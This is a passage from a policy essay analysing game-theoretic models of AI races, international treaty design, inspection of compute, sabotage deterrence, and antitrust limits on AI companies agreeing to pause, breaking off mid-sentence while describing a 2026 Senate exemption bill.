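A leader can share knowledge instead of money. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a pact between two states in a race for transformative AI. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. In return, the laggard does no research of its own. If either breaks the pact, they race. While the pact holds, the leader is sure to finish first, the laggard gets tested technology without having to develop it, and only one state runs dangerous experiments.

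In their main example, the pact works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, its chance of overtaking the leader is too good for it to give up the race. If it is three or more behind, the leader has too little to fear from it to keep sharing. The example assumes that the loss from defeat is four times the gain from winning. If the two are equal, no gap works, because the leader would rather risk a race than share. A larger loss from defeat can therefore make the pact possible, whereas greater enmity never helped in the models where developers could choose only how safe to be.

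When ordinary discoveries have little value, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out even without a pact. No pact can hold when their value is very high, whatever the gap between leader and laggard.

Sharing knowledge can sustain a deal between the leader and the laggard in cases where cash payments fail. If the leader pays the laggard not to do research, the gap between them grows until the laggard can no longer seriously challenge the leader, who then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and resumes the race earlier, so the deal may never begin. A single large payment in advance also fails, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to punish a leader that stops sharing.

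Inspection helps, but some pacts can work without it. A laggard that does research in secret has to pay for it, can't openly use what it finds, and may cause an accident that reveals the research. If it does no research, it still receives the leader's older discoveries. For some parameter values in the model, these incentives are enough to make the laggard comply even when the leader can't observe its research at all.

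Stafford and Trager compare the pact to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers share civilian technology with states that renounce the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union at first negotiated only a ban on spreading weapons, but other countries insisted on getting something in return. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. However, some studies have found that civilian assistance makes a state more likely to seek a bomb. The same could easily happen with AI, where it is hard to tell which discoveries are useful without also helping to build a more powerful system.

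### Rewards, newcomers and borders

Developers may not calculate as carefully as these models assume. In the evolutionary models of The Anh Han and colleagues, firms copy competitors that do well. Bova and colleagues report that, without outside incentives, firms in these evolutionary models often ignore safety norms in the hope of beating their rivals. Han and colleagues (2021) found that penalties for unsafe firms can slow them down but can also suppress worthwhile innovation, while rewards for safe firms often avoid that side effect. Stafford and Trager object that evolutionary models leave out strategic choices and rely on a kind of natural selection to weed out unsafe developers. That selection requires some developers to survive, so it would fail if a catastrophe ruined everyone.

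Rewards are also expensive. In the LessWrong example, paying a developer just over 5 to pause has the same effect on its choice as charging it just over 5 to build. But if the charge works, no developer builds, so none has to pay it. A reward has to be paid to every developer that pauses, and it attracts newcomers who threaten to build so that they will be paid to stop.

Charges discourage newcomers. An established company can put up a deposit of 200 more easily than a start-up can, so the rule may protect the companies it was supposed to restrain. This could have some safety benefit, since danger falls with fewer developers in most of the race models. The greater worry is that leading firms will help write the rules and choose requirements that burden their rivals without reducing the risk. A charge based on the danger of each system would be harder to misuse in this way than a flat fee,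 but it brings back the problem of measuring that danger.

A country that acts alone may only move the work abroad. Suppose both developers in the LessWrong example are building, each in its own country, and A's government imposes a charge of 10. A stops and B builds alone. The risk of catastrophe stays at 5%, but A's payoff falls from −4.5 to −14 and B's rises from −4.5 to 5. A government that foresees this will not impose the charge, even if it is as worried about the danger as anyone.

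A country could instead charge for selling AI systems within its borders, wherever the developer is based. If its market were large, it could influence foreign firms this way, as long as they needed its customers. The charge would not affect a foreign government that built a system for its own use.

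## Design agreements between states that hold without a world government

Restraining a foreign government that builds AI for its own use requires an agreement with that government. No court or police force can make a powerful state keep its word, so a treaty between such states has to be self-enforcing.

### What a treaty has to deter

States can refuse to sign a treaty, and those that sign can usually leave after giving notice. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) that a treaty must above all deter states from staying out. The worst a member can plausibly do is act as if it had never joined, so a credible penalty that prevents this will also prevent smaller breaches. Harstad, in *On International Cooperation* (2024), thinks compliance can be the harder problem. Everyone can see who has joined, but a member that cheats in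 secret benefits from the others' restraint until they find out. This concern applies more to AI than to climate change, because a country can hide a training run more easily than a coal industry.

States keep most of the treaties they sign. Barrett noted that this may only mean they sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway.

Punishing a breach usually hurts the punishers too, so they may prefer to forgive it. Two states can get around this by agreeing on a punishment that benefits the victim. Suppose the payoffs are those from Axelrod's tournament, and a player who cheats must make amends by cooperating for one round while the victim defects. The victim gets 5 in that round instead of 3, so it has no reason to forgive early. With later rounds weighted at 90% as before, the cheater gets 29.3 in total, less than the 30 from cooperating throughout.

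When an agreement has many members, states that punish a cheat by dropping their own efforts also lose the benefits of each other's efforts, so they would rather renegotiate and carry on. Barrett reported that once states can renegotiate, a group of three or more may be unable to sustain full cooperation, however patient its members are. Full cooperation is often hardest to sustain when there is most to gain, because deterring cheats then takes penalties too damaging to the states imposing them to be believable. Making amends is also riskier with AI than in a tournament, since the victim would have to develop a dangerous technology while the cheat paused its own development.

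### Why the stable coalition is small

Barrett's best-known result concerns which states join an agreement. He analysed it in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and developed it in a 2003 book. *Public Goods Agreements with Other-Regarding Preferences* (Kolstad, 2011) gives its simplest form. Suppose there are 100 states, and each can pay 1 to give every state, including itself, a benefit of 0.3. No state would pay alone. Coalition members do whatever is best for them as a group, and the other states pay nothing.

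| Members of the coalition | Payoff to each member if they pay | Payoff to each outsider if they pay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 29 | |

In a coalition of three, each member would lose by contributing, so none does. In a coalition of four, each member gains 0.2 when all contribute. If one left, the other three would stop contributing and the leaver would get nothing, so all four stay. A fifth state would get 0.5 by joining but 1.2 by staying out, so it doesn't join. The only stable coalition that contributes therefore has four members.

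The number of states in the world does not affect this calculation. With 100 states, the coalition achieves 4% of the possible gain. Large coalitions form mainly when they achieve little. If each payment gave every state 0.6, universal cooperation would be worth twice as much, but the stable coalition would have only two members. If each payment gave 0.06, the stable coalition would have 17 members, because paying is worthwhile only if at least that many states pay.

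Other assumptions lead to similarly small coalitions. Harstad reports that in a standard model where costs rise with effort, at most three countries join an agreement. Nordhaus (2015) found in *Climate Clubs* that ten identical countries would form five separate pairs and tax carbon at a fifth of the best rate.

### How trade, chips and small numbers change the result

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits substances that destroy the ozone layer, and it has done much better than this model predicts. According to the WTO, it entered into force in 1989 and achieved universal ratification in 2009. Its members rely on trade rules as well as the benefit of a healthy ozone layer. UNEP's *Article 4* required each member to ban imports of the main controlled substances from non-members, starting in 1990.

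Suppose such a rule makes every outsider in the 100-state example lose 0.02 in trade for each member of the coalition. A state that joins pays 1 toward the public good and gets 0.3 back, a net loss of 0.7. Once more than 35 states have joined, staying out loses a state more than 0.7, so the rest do better to join too, and universal membership is stable. The decision to join is now a stag hunt, although paying for the public good is still a prisoner's dilemma.

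Governments often hesitate to impose sanctions because they lose trade too. Barrett argued that the Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade was credible because members worried that production would move to countries outside the treaty, so they gained by blocking trade with those countries. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other parties' threat to restrict trade with it was enough to secure its compliance. Rich members also covered poorer members' compliance costs, which made it fairer to threaten the poorer members with trade restrictions.

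Nordhaus proposed a similar "climate club", whose members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The table gives his estimates, in billions of 2011 dollars a year, for the United States when other rich countries have joined a club with a price of $25 a ton.

| | United States joins | United States stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
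| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

In his simulations with 15 regions, no region joined without a tariff. At a target carbon price of $25 a ton, a 2% tariff was enough for full participation, and at $50 a 5% tariff achieved more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring every region in, because the cost of joining rises steeply with the target price while the cost of facing the tariff stays the same. With medium tariffs, the average carbon price was lower under the $100 target than under the $50 target.

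The American figures also depend on having non-members to tax. Of the 44.1, the United States gets 36.7 mainly from the tariff on them. Nordhaus assumed that these countries do not retaliate, which would be optimistic in a quarrel between the United States and China.

Computer chips may provide better leverage over AI than tariffs do. Frontier development requires thousands of specialised, expensive chips from a concentrated supply chain. If the countries in that chain agreed to supply only members of the agreement, an outsider would lose the means to compete as well as some trade. Suppliers would give up sales, but, as with the Montreal ban, they would also keep dangerous development from moving abroad. The threat would be much weaker against a state that can make enough chips itself.

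Agreements are also easier to sustain when few parties are essential. If only four states could build the technology, the coalition of four in Barrett's model would include everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. An agreement would therefore need only two parties at first, but others would become essential if those two did nothing about them.

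### Where the comparison with climate fails

Each ton of carbon that a country cuts does a little good whatever others do, but the benefit of restraint in a technology race, as noted earlier, depends on whether others also hold back. Suppose that five states could each give up 1 unit of benefit by holding back, and that each would receive 2 units, but only if all five held back. A state that left the agreement would save 1 unit and lose 2, so it could not gain by free riding, and full cooperation is stable.

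The same feature makes trust more fragile. A state should contribute only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that all four others will. If their choices are independent, it must be about 84% sure of each. Nordhaus's model has no catastrophic threshold, but he thought that adding one could make coalitions unstable, because if several combinations of countries could keep emissions below the threshold, each country would want to leave the cuts to others.

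A state that secretly built superintelligence might gain power over its neighbours, which a country doesn't do by burning more coal, so the penalties have to be larger than in a climate agreement. In Nordhaus's example, a 4% tariff costs the United States $15.6 billion a year if it stays out of the climate agreement. Four American companies planned to spend about 40 times as much on AI this year, so a tariff like that would hardly deter a government that expected to win the race to superintelligence.

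Timing makes an agreement easier to reach on AI than on climate change. Climate policy imposes costs now, while most of its benefits go to later generations, who can't vote. But anyone who expects an AI disaster within a few years has a selfish reason to prevent it.

### How a shifting balance of power undoes deals

Fighting and arming are wasteful, so there is nearly always a division of the spoils that both sides would prefer to conflict. Rivals may still fail to agree on one because of a commitment problem, meaning that one of them would later gain by breaking the deal. Fearon illustrated this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather leave each other alone than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep such a truce, and the prospect of future dealings doesn't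 deter betrayal because a dead victim can't retaliate.

Fearon doubted that the advantage of shooting first had often caused wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. But a coming change in the balance of power can cause a war by itself. Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the two sides save by not fighting.

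Suppose that A and B divide 100 a year, and that a war would give everything to the winner but permanently destroy 20% of it. Each has an even chance of winning today, but next year A's chance will rise to 90%. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 80 = 40 a year. If it waits, A can threaten a war from which A would expect 0.9 × 80 = 72 a year, so B will have to settle for 28. If B is patient, it will therefore attack. Both would have preferred 50 each forever, but A can't credibly promise to keep accepting 50 once it is stronger.

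In this example, B attacks if A's chance of winning will rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroyed only 10%, a rise of more than 11 points would be enough, and if it destroyed half, no rise would be enough. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state has superintelligence. Nuclear weapons are the best reason to doubt this. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Fearon argues that AGI will not enable a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power or provide a perfect defence. If he is right, an invasion would remain ruinous and the shift in power would be smaller than many expect. But a government that disagreed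 might still attack.

For the same reason, a state that plans to build superintelligence can't credibly promise to share the benefits. A joint pause is easier to keep because it limits the shift in power, at least until the parties' stocks of chips change the balance of power.

Concessions can also shift power. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which each piece of territory a state gives up makes its rival stronger and leads to further demands. The states avoid war as long as each small concession causes only a small shift. But if the states are patient and one concession includes a mountain pass that transforms the military balance, they fight. A state leading in AI would likewise find it safer to put its chips under inspection in small batches, each matched by its rival, than to give up its whole lead when it signs.

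### Why states refuse to be inspected

States rarely agree to inspection, even though it seems to solve the problem of secret cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors who can see enough to catch cheating may also learn where a country is weak and how best to attack it.

An invented example based on their model shows how this can rule out every deal. State B can work on a forbidden weapon at a cost of 1 a year, with a 20% chance of success. Success would be worth 30 more to B than returning to an arms race, so B can expect to gain 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5 by trying. A deal would save the two states a total of 10. State A can offer B part of that, but will withdraw the offer if B succeeds or gets caught.

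Without inspectors, A has a 10% chance of noticing a year's work that hasn't yet succeeded, so B would lose its reward with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%. Even if B received the whole 10, its expected loss would be 2.8, which is less than the gain of 5. With inspectors, the chance of noticing is 50% and B loses its reward with probability 60%. A reward of about 8.3 then deters B and leaves A with about 1.7. But if what the inspectors learn raises A's payoff from attacking by more than 1.7, A would do better to attack, so B foresees this and keeps the inspectors out.

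Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off between verifying compliance and exposing a state's weaknesses in arms races that account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War, although it had little left to hide, because it thought the United States would use what they saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This obstruction sustained suspicion and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements similarly covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself, and the superpowers accepted inspectors only where they would learn little beyond whether the other side was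 complying.

Hostility alone doesn't rule out a deal. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points to a range of cases in which states agreed to arms control despite tense relations. For AI, it is more useful to ask whether outsiders could verify compliance from a distance, as they can by counting warships, or only through on-site inspections, as with Iraq's weapons programmes.

Large AI data centres are hard to hide, but the same chips can run a chatbot, design a drug or plan a military operation. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for states, which want to limit the military uses of such technology without losing the civilian ones. In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues' collection, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because checking how a country uses it would expose both military and economic secrets.

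### What inspectors of AI development could check

Scher and colleagues' proposal avoids part of this difficulty by limiting the amount of computation instead of its purpose. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, would have to be kept at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

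| What to check | How | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Track new ones from the factory; find old ones through company reports, sales records and spying | Chips that changed hands before tracking began |
| Data centres | Monitor power use; inspect suspicious sites at short notice | Small or military sites |
| Training runs | Keep inspectors at declared sites, and later add tamper-resistant devices to chips | Protecting the site's other secrets |
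| Research and staff | Ban certain research; rely on intelligence and whistleblowers | Ideas need little equipment |

As of late 2026, states can track new chips and post inspectors at known data centres. Devices that report how a chip is being used without revealing anything else would ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, but in Scher and colleagues' plan the parties would still have to develop them. Until then, the plan relies on inspectors with continuing physical access. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to begin with the most intrusive form of inspection, when the parties trust each other least.

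Inspectors at a declared site could probably notice a forbidden run within days. Finding an undeclared site could take far longer, and whether they would find it in time depends on how many chips the site has. The table gives a rough answer, assuming each chip is an H100 that performs 5 × 10^14 operations a second, about half its usual maximum.

| Hidden chips | Time for a run of 10^24 | Time for a run of 10^26 |
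|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 6 years |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 8 months |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 23 days |

A state with 1,000 hidden chips could break the proposed limit in about three weeks, probably before anyone noticed. A training run 100 times the limit would take the same chips six years. It would take 10,000 chips eight months, but they would draw around 10 megawatts, as much as several thousand homes, and an intelligence agency could look for that. Newer chips are faster and would shorten all these times. A cheat could also try to link many groups of 16 chips, although slow connections between the groups would delay the run.

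Barrett criticised the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, for working on emission targets before asking what they could enforce. By that standard, a limit of 10^26 operations would be much easier to defend than 10^24. Scher and colleagues prefer the lower number because nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a dangerous system. A precise limit on computation doesn't remove that uncertainty. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, groups that didn't know the threshold for disaster also agreed on precise targets, and most members broke their pledges.

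Research is the hardest part to verify. It produces better algorithms, which get more out of the same computation. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a permitted training run of 10^24 operations in two years' time would match one of 9 × 10^24 today. Restricting research would slow this, but a small group can work on an idea without leaving much evidence. Existing AI systems can also help with AI research, so inspectors who checked only that chips were not training new models would miss some of the progress.

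### A verified halt to superintelligence

Under Scher and colleagues' plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing systems. Both would sit on a council that runs the agreement, and each could use its own intelligence services to check the other. They would offer other countries security guarantees and access to AI to join, and sanction those that refused. The plan has stages, so the parties could start with weaker measures.

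The researchers acknowledge that a halt would forgo useful inventions, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also see no political will for it currently. They still favor a halt because they think superintelligence built with current methods would probably escape control. Someone who puts that risk at 1% could reasonably reject the plan, and a government that held this view would be the most tempted to cheat.

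Some people who take the danger of conflict seriously also criticize slowing down. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI when states can't tell how far their rivals have got. She thinks a faster, more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that fast races lead developers to cut corners. Kreps's argument is strongest against a poorly inspected halt, which would prolong the uncertainty, whereas a well-verified halt would reduce it. Her alternative also depends on openness, which racing states have little reason to offer.

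### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States might restrain each other without a signed agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could start with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Because each state knows this, none should make such a bid. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

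The threat of sabotage works only if a state would do better by carrying it out than by doing nothing or building too. In the LessWrong example with a 5% risk of catastrophe, a state whose rival has started building gets −14 if it does nothing and −4.5 if it builds too. Successful sabotage would restore the joint pause, worth 0, while a failed attempt would leave the state with −14. Even if the attempt itself did not reduce the state's payoff, sabotage would be better than building only if it had more than a 68% chance of success. If retaliation would reduce the saboteur's payoff by 5, building would be better even if sabotage were certain to succeed.

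If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, sabotage is worthwhile with at least a 31% chance of success when there is no retaliation, or 50% when retaliation lowers the saboteur's payoff by 5. The threat of sabotage is therefore most believable between states that both consider the technology very dangerous. Those states would also find it easiest to agree on a pause.

Sabotage also needs good intelligence, because a state might strike too late and lose, or strike too early and start a war over a project that posed no threat. In his chapter of the RAND collection, Karl Mueller considers how to prevent such attacks. A developer can harden and hide its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals by being open or sharing technology. Hardening and hiding facilities would undermine the deterrence that Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on. Mueller also points out that a victim may not know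 who was behind a cyberattack, which weakens the threat of retaliation and makes covert sabotage more tempting.

This kind of deterrence could still support a treaty. The threat of attack would give states a reason to accept inspection, since openness might persuade a nervous rival not to strike, but they would also fear that a list of their data centres would show a rival what to attack. Deterrence could permanently replace an agreement only if rivals judged each other's progress correctly every time.

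### Limited deals on shared dangers

Rivals that can't agree on who should lead in AI may still agree to prevent outcomes that neither wants. Fearon expects AGI to be dangerous mainly because it helps individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons and undermine societies from within. The United States and China would both be targets. An agreement to keep such help out of publicly available systems would give neither an advantage over the other, so both would have much less reason to break it.

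Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for example by using separate hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Companies would join to win government contracts and to avoid being shut out of valuable markets, much as countries join a climate club. This would ease the problem that keeps AI in the dead zone, but it would not stop a company from building superintelligence for civilian purposes.

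The usual objection to limited deals, made by Barrett, is that states easily agree to do what they would do anyway. In November 2024, for instance, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which probably required no change from either country. A small deal can still be useful if it creates something a larger one would need, such as a register of chips or practice in inspecting each other's sites. Negotiators who want that benefit should prefer promises that both sides can check, even if that means promising less.

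### Where the United States and China stand

Neither the American nor the Chinese government supported a slowdown when several heads of American AI companies called for one in September 2026. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, President Trump ruled it out because it would let China catch up. He said the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way, adding that "whoever wins AI, wins". His concern about China catching up is an objection to slowing down while China continues, so it would not rule out a joint pause that the United States could verify. But his remark about winning implies that the prize is very large, and he might therefore want to break even a joint pause.

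Beijing described the calls as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had called for a slowdown in the same essay in which he wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. The Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance. His statement rejected the American framing more than international rules, but it included no offer to limit China's own development.

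Limited deals are the only one of these designs that both governments could pursue without contradicting what they said in September. For a verified halt, the White House would have to think the danger was larger or the potential gain smaller than Trump has suggested. China would also have to see the proposal as something other than a way to preserve the American lead.

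## Check whether competing firms may lawfully agree to slow down

Neither government is ready to negotiate a halt, so the leading companies might try to agree to slow down. In most industries, an agreement between rivals to produce less is a cartel, and customers can sue over it. An analyst has to check whether the law allows such an agreement and whether the public should want the law to allow it.

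### When a safety agreement is also a cartel

Suppose developers A and B share a market. Each has revenue of 100 a year and spends 60 of it on improving its models, leaving a profit of 40. If only one cut its spending to 30, it would lose 40 in revenue to its rival, and its profit would fall to 30. If both cut to 30, neither would lose customers, and each would make a profit of 70. But either could then raise its profit to 80 by returning to 60 while the other stayed at 30. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Customers benefit because the firms can't escape it, and competition law exists largely to keep firms in such dilemmas.

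Suppose competing firms agree to slow development, which costs their customers 90 a year in worse products and saves the firms 60 a year together. If the technology is safe, the agreement causes a net loss of 30 a year, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces expected harm to the public by more than that. The firms gain from signing however dangerous the technology is, so their willingness to sign is not evidence of danger.

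The same problem can arise in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, which assumes that a firm's own progress raises its profits more than its rival's progress lowers them. If the reverse were true, the firms would want to slow down together even if there were no danger.

Some features of an agreement can help to tell the two motives apart.

| | Suggests a safety agreement | Suggests a cartel |
|---|---|---|
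| Start and end | A failed test starts the pause, and an outsider confirms the repair | A general slowdown with no stated end |
| Coverage | Systems with a named danger | All new products, or prices |
| Money and chips saved | Go to safety work | Go to profits |
| Newcomers | Can join on the same terms | Face rules that only large firms can afford |
| Records | Outsiders can inspect and publish them | Only the members see them |

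The third row is probably the best test of the firms' motives. If the agreement made A and B each spend the 30 they saved on safety research, their profits would stay at 40, and only firms that feared the danger would have a reason to sign. The test is imperfect, since a firm could relabel ordinary product work as safety research.

### How American law treats such agreements

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal per se, so firms can't argue that they had a good reason. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, legal researcher Felstead (2026) argues that a joint pause could easily be illegal per se, because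 it is in form an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

The Supreme Court has made exceptions. In a 1984 case about televised college football, it applied the rule of reason to a limit on output because teams can't hold a season without agreeing on some rules, but it still struck down the limit. AI developers would find that exception hard to use, since each can build and sell a model without the others' help.

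Safety might not count as a benefit even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more receptive to a safety argument about AI, because catastrophic risks fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. This is a good economic reason to distinguish the two cases, since a client who hires an engineer has some reason to pay for a safe building, but a chatbot subscriber has almost no reason to pay for everybody else's protection.

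### Restraint without an agreement

The law punishes agreements, and a firm that slows down on its own has not made one. It can also watch its rivals and respond to what they do, which courts call conscious parallelism and do not treat as illegal in itself. The retaliation strategies described earlier, in which a firm holds back for as long as its rival does, could therefore be lawful if each firm adopted them independently. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safeguards could also be lawful, as long as it is the company's own policy and not part of an agreement.

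Rivals usually need to talk before they can trust each other, and a court may infer an agreement from what they say. Even an unanswered offer carries some risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, settled a case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons. Valassis executives had used a public earnings call to set out how they would end a price war, which the FTC treated as an invitation to collude.

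### One pause in four versions

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a detailed scheme in which developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, which stop work on similar models. The developers then investigate the danger and resume work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions. The legal risks described below follow Felstead's assessment.

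| Version | What a developer commits to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public may press it to pause | Low |
| Mutual auditor | A contract with an auditor that tests every developer's models and triggers pauses | Medium |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with its competitors to pause when a model fails | High |
| Legal requirement | Obeying a statute | Very low |

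Of the ways to slow down, a voluntary pause is the easiest to defend legally but the least likely to work. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. A voluntary scheme has a better chance if developers trust each other and are in a stag hunt, where each does best by pausing if the others pause too.

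A pausing agreement can supply that trust, but Felstead points out that the terms that make it work are also evidence against the firms. A commitment, a duty to notify rivals, verification and penalties for leaving make a firm's promise more believable to its rivals, but also help to prove in court that competitors agreed to limit output.

With a mutual auditor, each firm signs only with the auditor. This is more defensible, but one firm's failed test still stops another firm's work. Courts have also treated similar sets of separate deals as agreements among competitors. Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers, one by one, to restrict their sales to discount clubs, each on the understanding that its competitors would too. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the toy makers had in effect agreed with each other. An auditor that only tested models and published the results,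 leaving each developer to decide what to do, would probably be legally safer. That would be enough in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each firm gains by continuing whatever the others do.

Some useful cooperation doesn't limit output. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that competition can lead companies to invest too little in safety, and that companies can partly solve this collective action problem. Their recommendations included joint work on shared problems and openness to oversight. Two firms that develop a better safety test together give customers something extra without taking anything away, so such work carries much less legal risk than a pause, though it also does much less to slow a race.

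### Standards and government immunity

Competitors may write safety standards together, and courts generally judge these by the rule of reason. A standards body could specify which tests a model should pass before release. Rules about how fast its members may develop models would be harder to defend in court.

Firms can also use standards to exclude competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit who feared competition from plastic pipe recruited new members to a fire safety association and packed its annual meeting to keep plastic out of a widely used electrical code. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that they had no immunity from an antitrust suit. Plastic conduit did raise some real questions about fire, which made the steel makers' safety argument more useful to them. Leading AI firms could similarly write tests that their own models pass most easily.

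Government can provide immunity in a few ways. Competitors may jointly ask for a law, even one that would harm their rivals, because the right to petition protects them. A US state can replace competition with regulation if it does so clearly and actively supervises the firms. Congress can order firms to stop or exempt them from the antitrust laws. Informal approval is not enough. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that federal officials' alleged knowledge of a scheme to support petrol prices did not protect the oil companies behind it.

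### The European Union

EU law poses similar difficulties. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". Firms can escape the ban if their agreement brings economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Developers would have to show that slowing development counted as progress, which they might manage if it made the product safer.

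In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The carmakers had the technology to do better, so their agreement held back a public benefit. AI developers could similarly hold back safety improvements by treating a shared safety standard as a maximum. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that the EU's antitrust chief is unlikely to welcome a request for special treatment, and an American exemption would not bind the Commission.

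### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers allege an agreement to slow down, formed largely on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown and the other companies' leaders publicly supported it. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

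The plaintiffs object to the companies replacing each firm's own accountability with "collective restraint." They do not object to one company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. This avoids a direct attack on the right to petition, but they must still prove that a public exchange of support was an agreement and not just several companies backing the same proposal. To win damages, they must also show that subscribers lost something, which is difficult if development never slowed. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December.

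Even a weak case can deter firms. Successful plaintiffs get triple damages, and Felstead notes that state attorneys general can sue even when the federal government prefers not to. If a slowdown made a $20-a-month subscription 5% less valuable, each subscriber would lose $12 a year and could recover $36. For 50 million subscribers, damages would total $1.8 billion for each year of the slowdown.

Such a liability makes pausing less attractive. In the LessWrong example with a 20% risk of catastrophe, each side should pause if it thinks the other is more than 44% likely to pause. If a successful joint pause exposed each side to an expected legal cost of 5, the threshold would rise to 62%. If the cost were above 10, each side would do better by building even if it were certain that the other would pause.

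### The request for an exemption

In the essay, Amodei said that the government would not need to join the companies' talks, but should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption before beginning. Amodei's caution is easier to justify legally, because even if an agency promised not to sue, the companies' customers still could, and only Congress could reliably protect the companies from those lawsuits.

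Members of Congress had already drafted such protection. In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill would let firms share information about certain dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, theft by foreign adversaries, loss of control and self-improving AI that could lead to any of these. It would also exempt agreements to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI, on several conditions:

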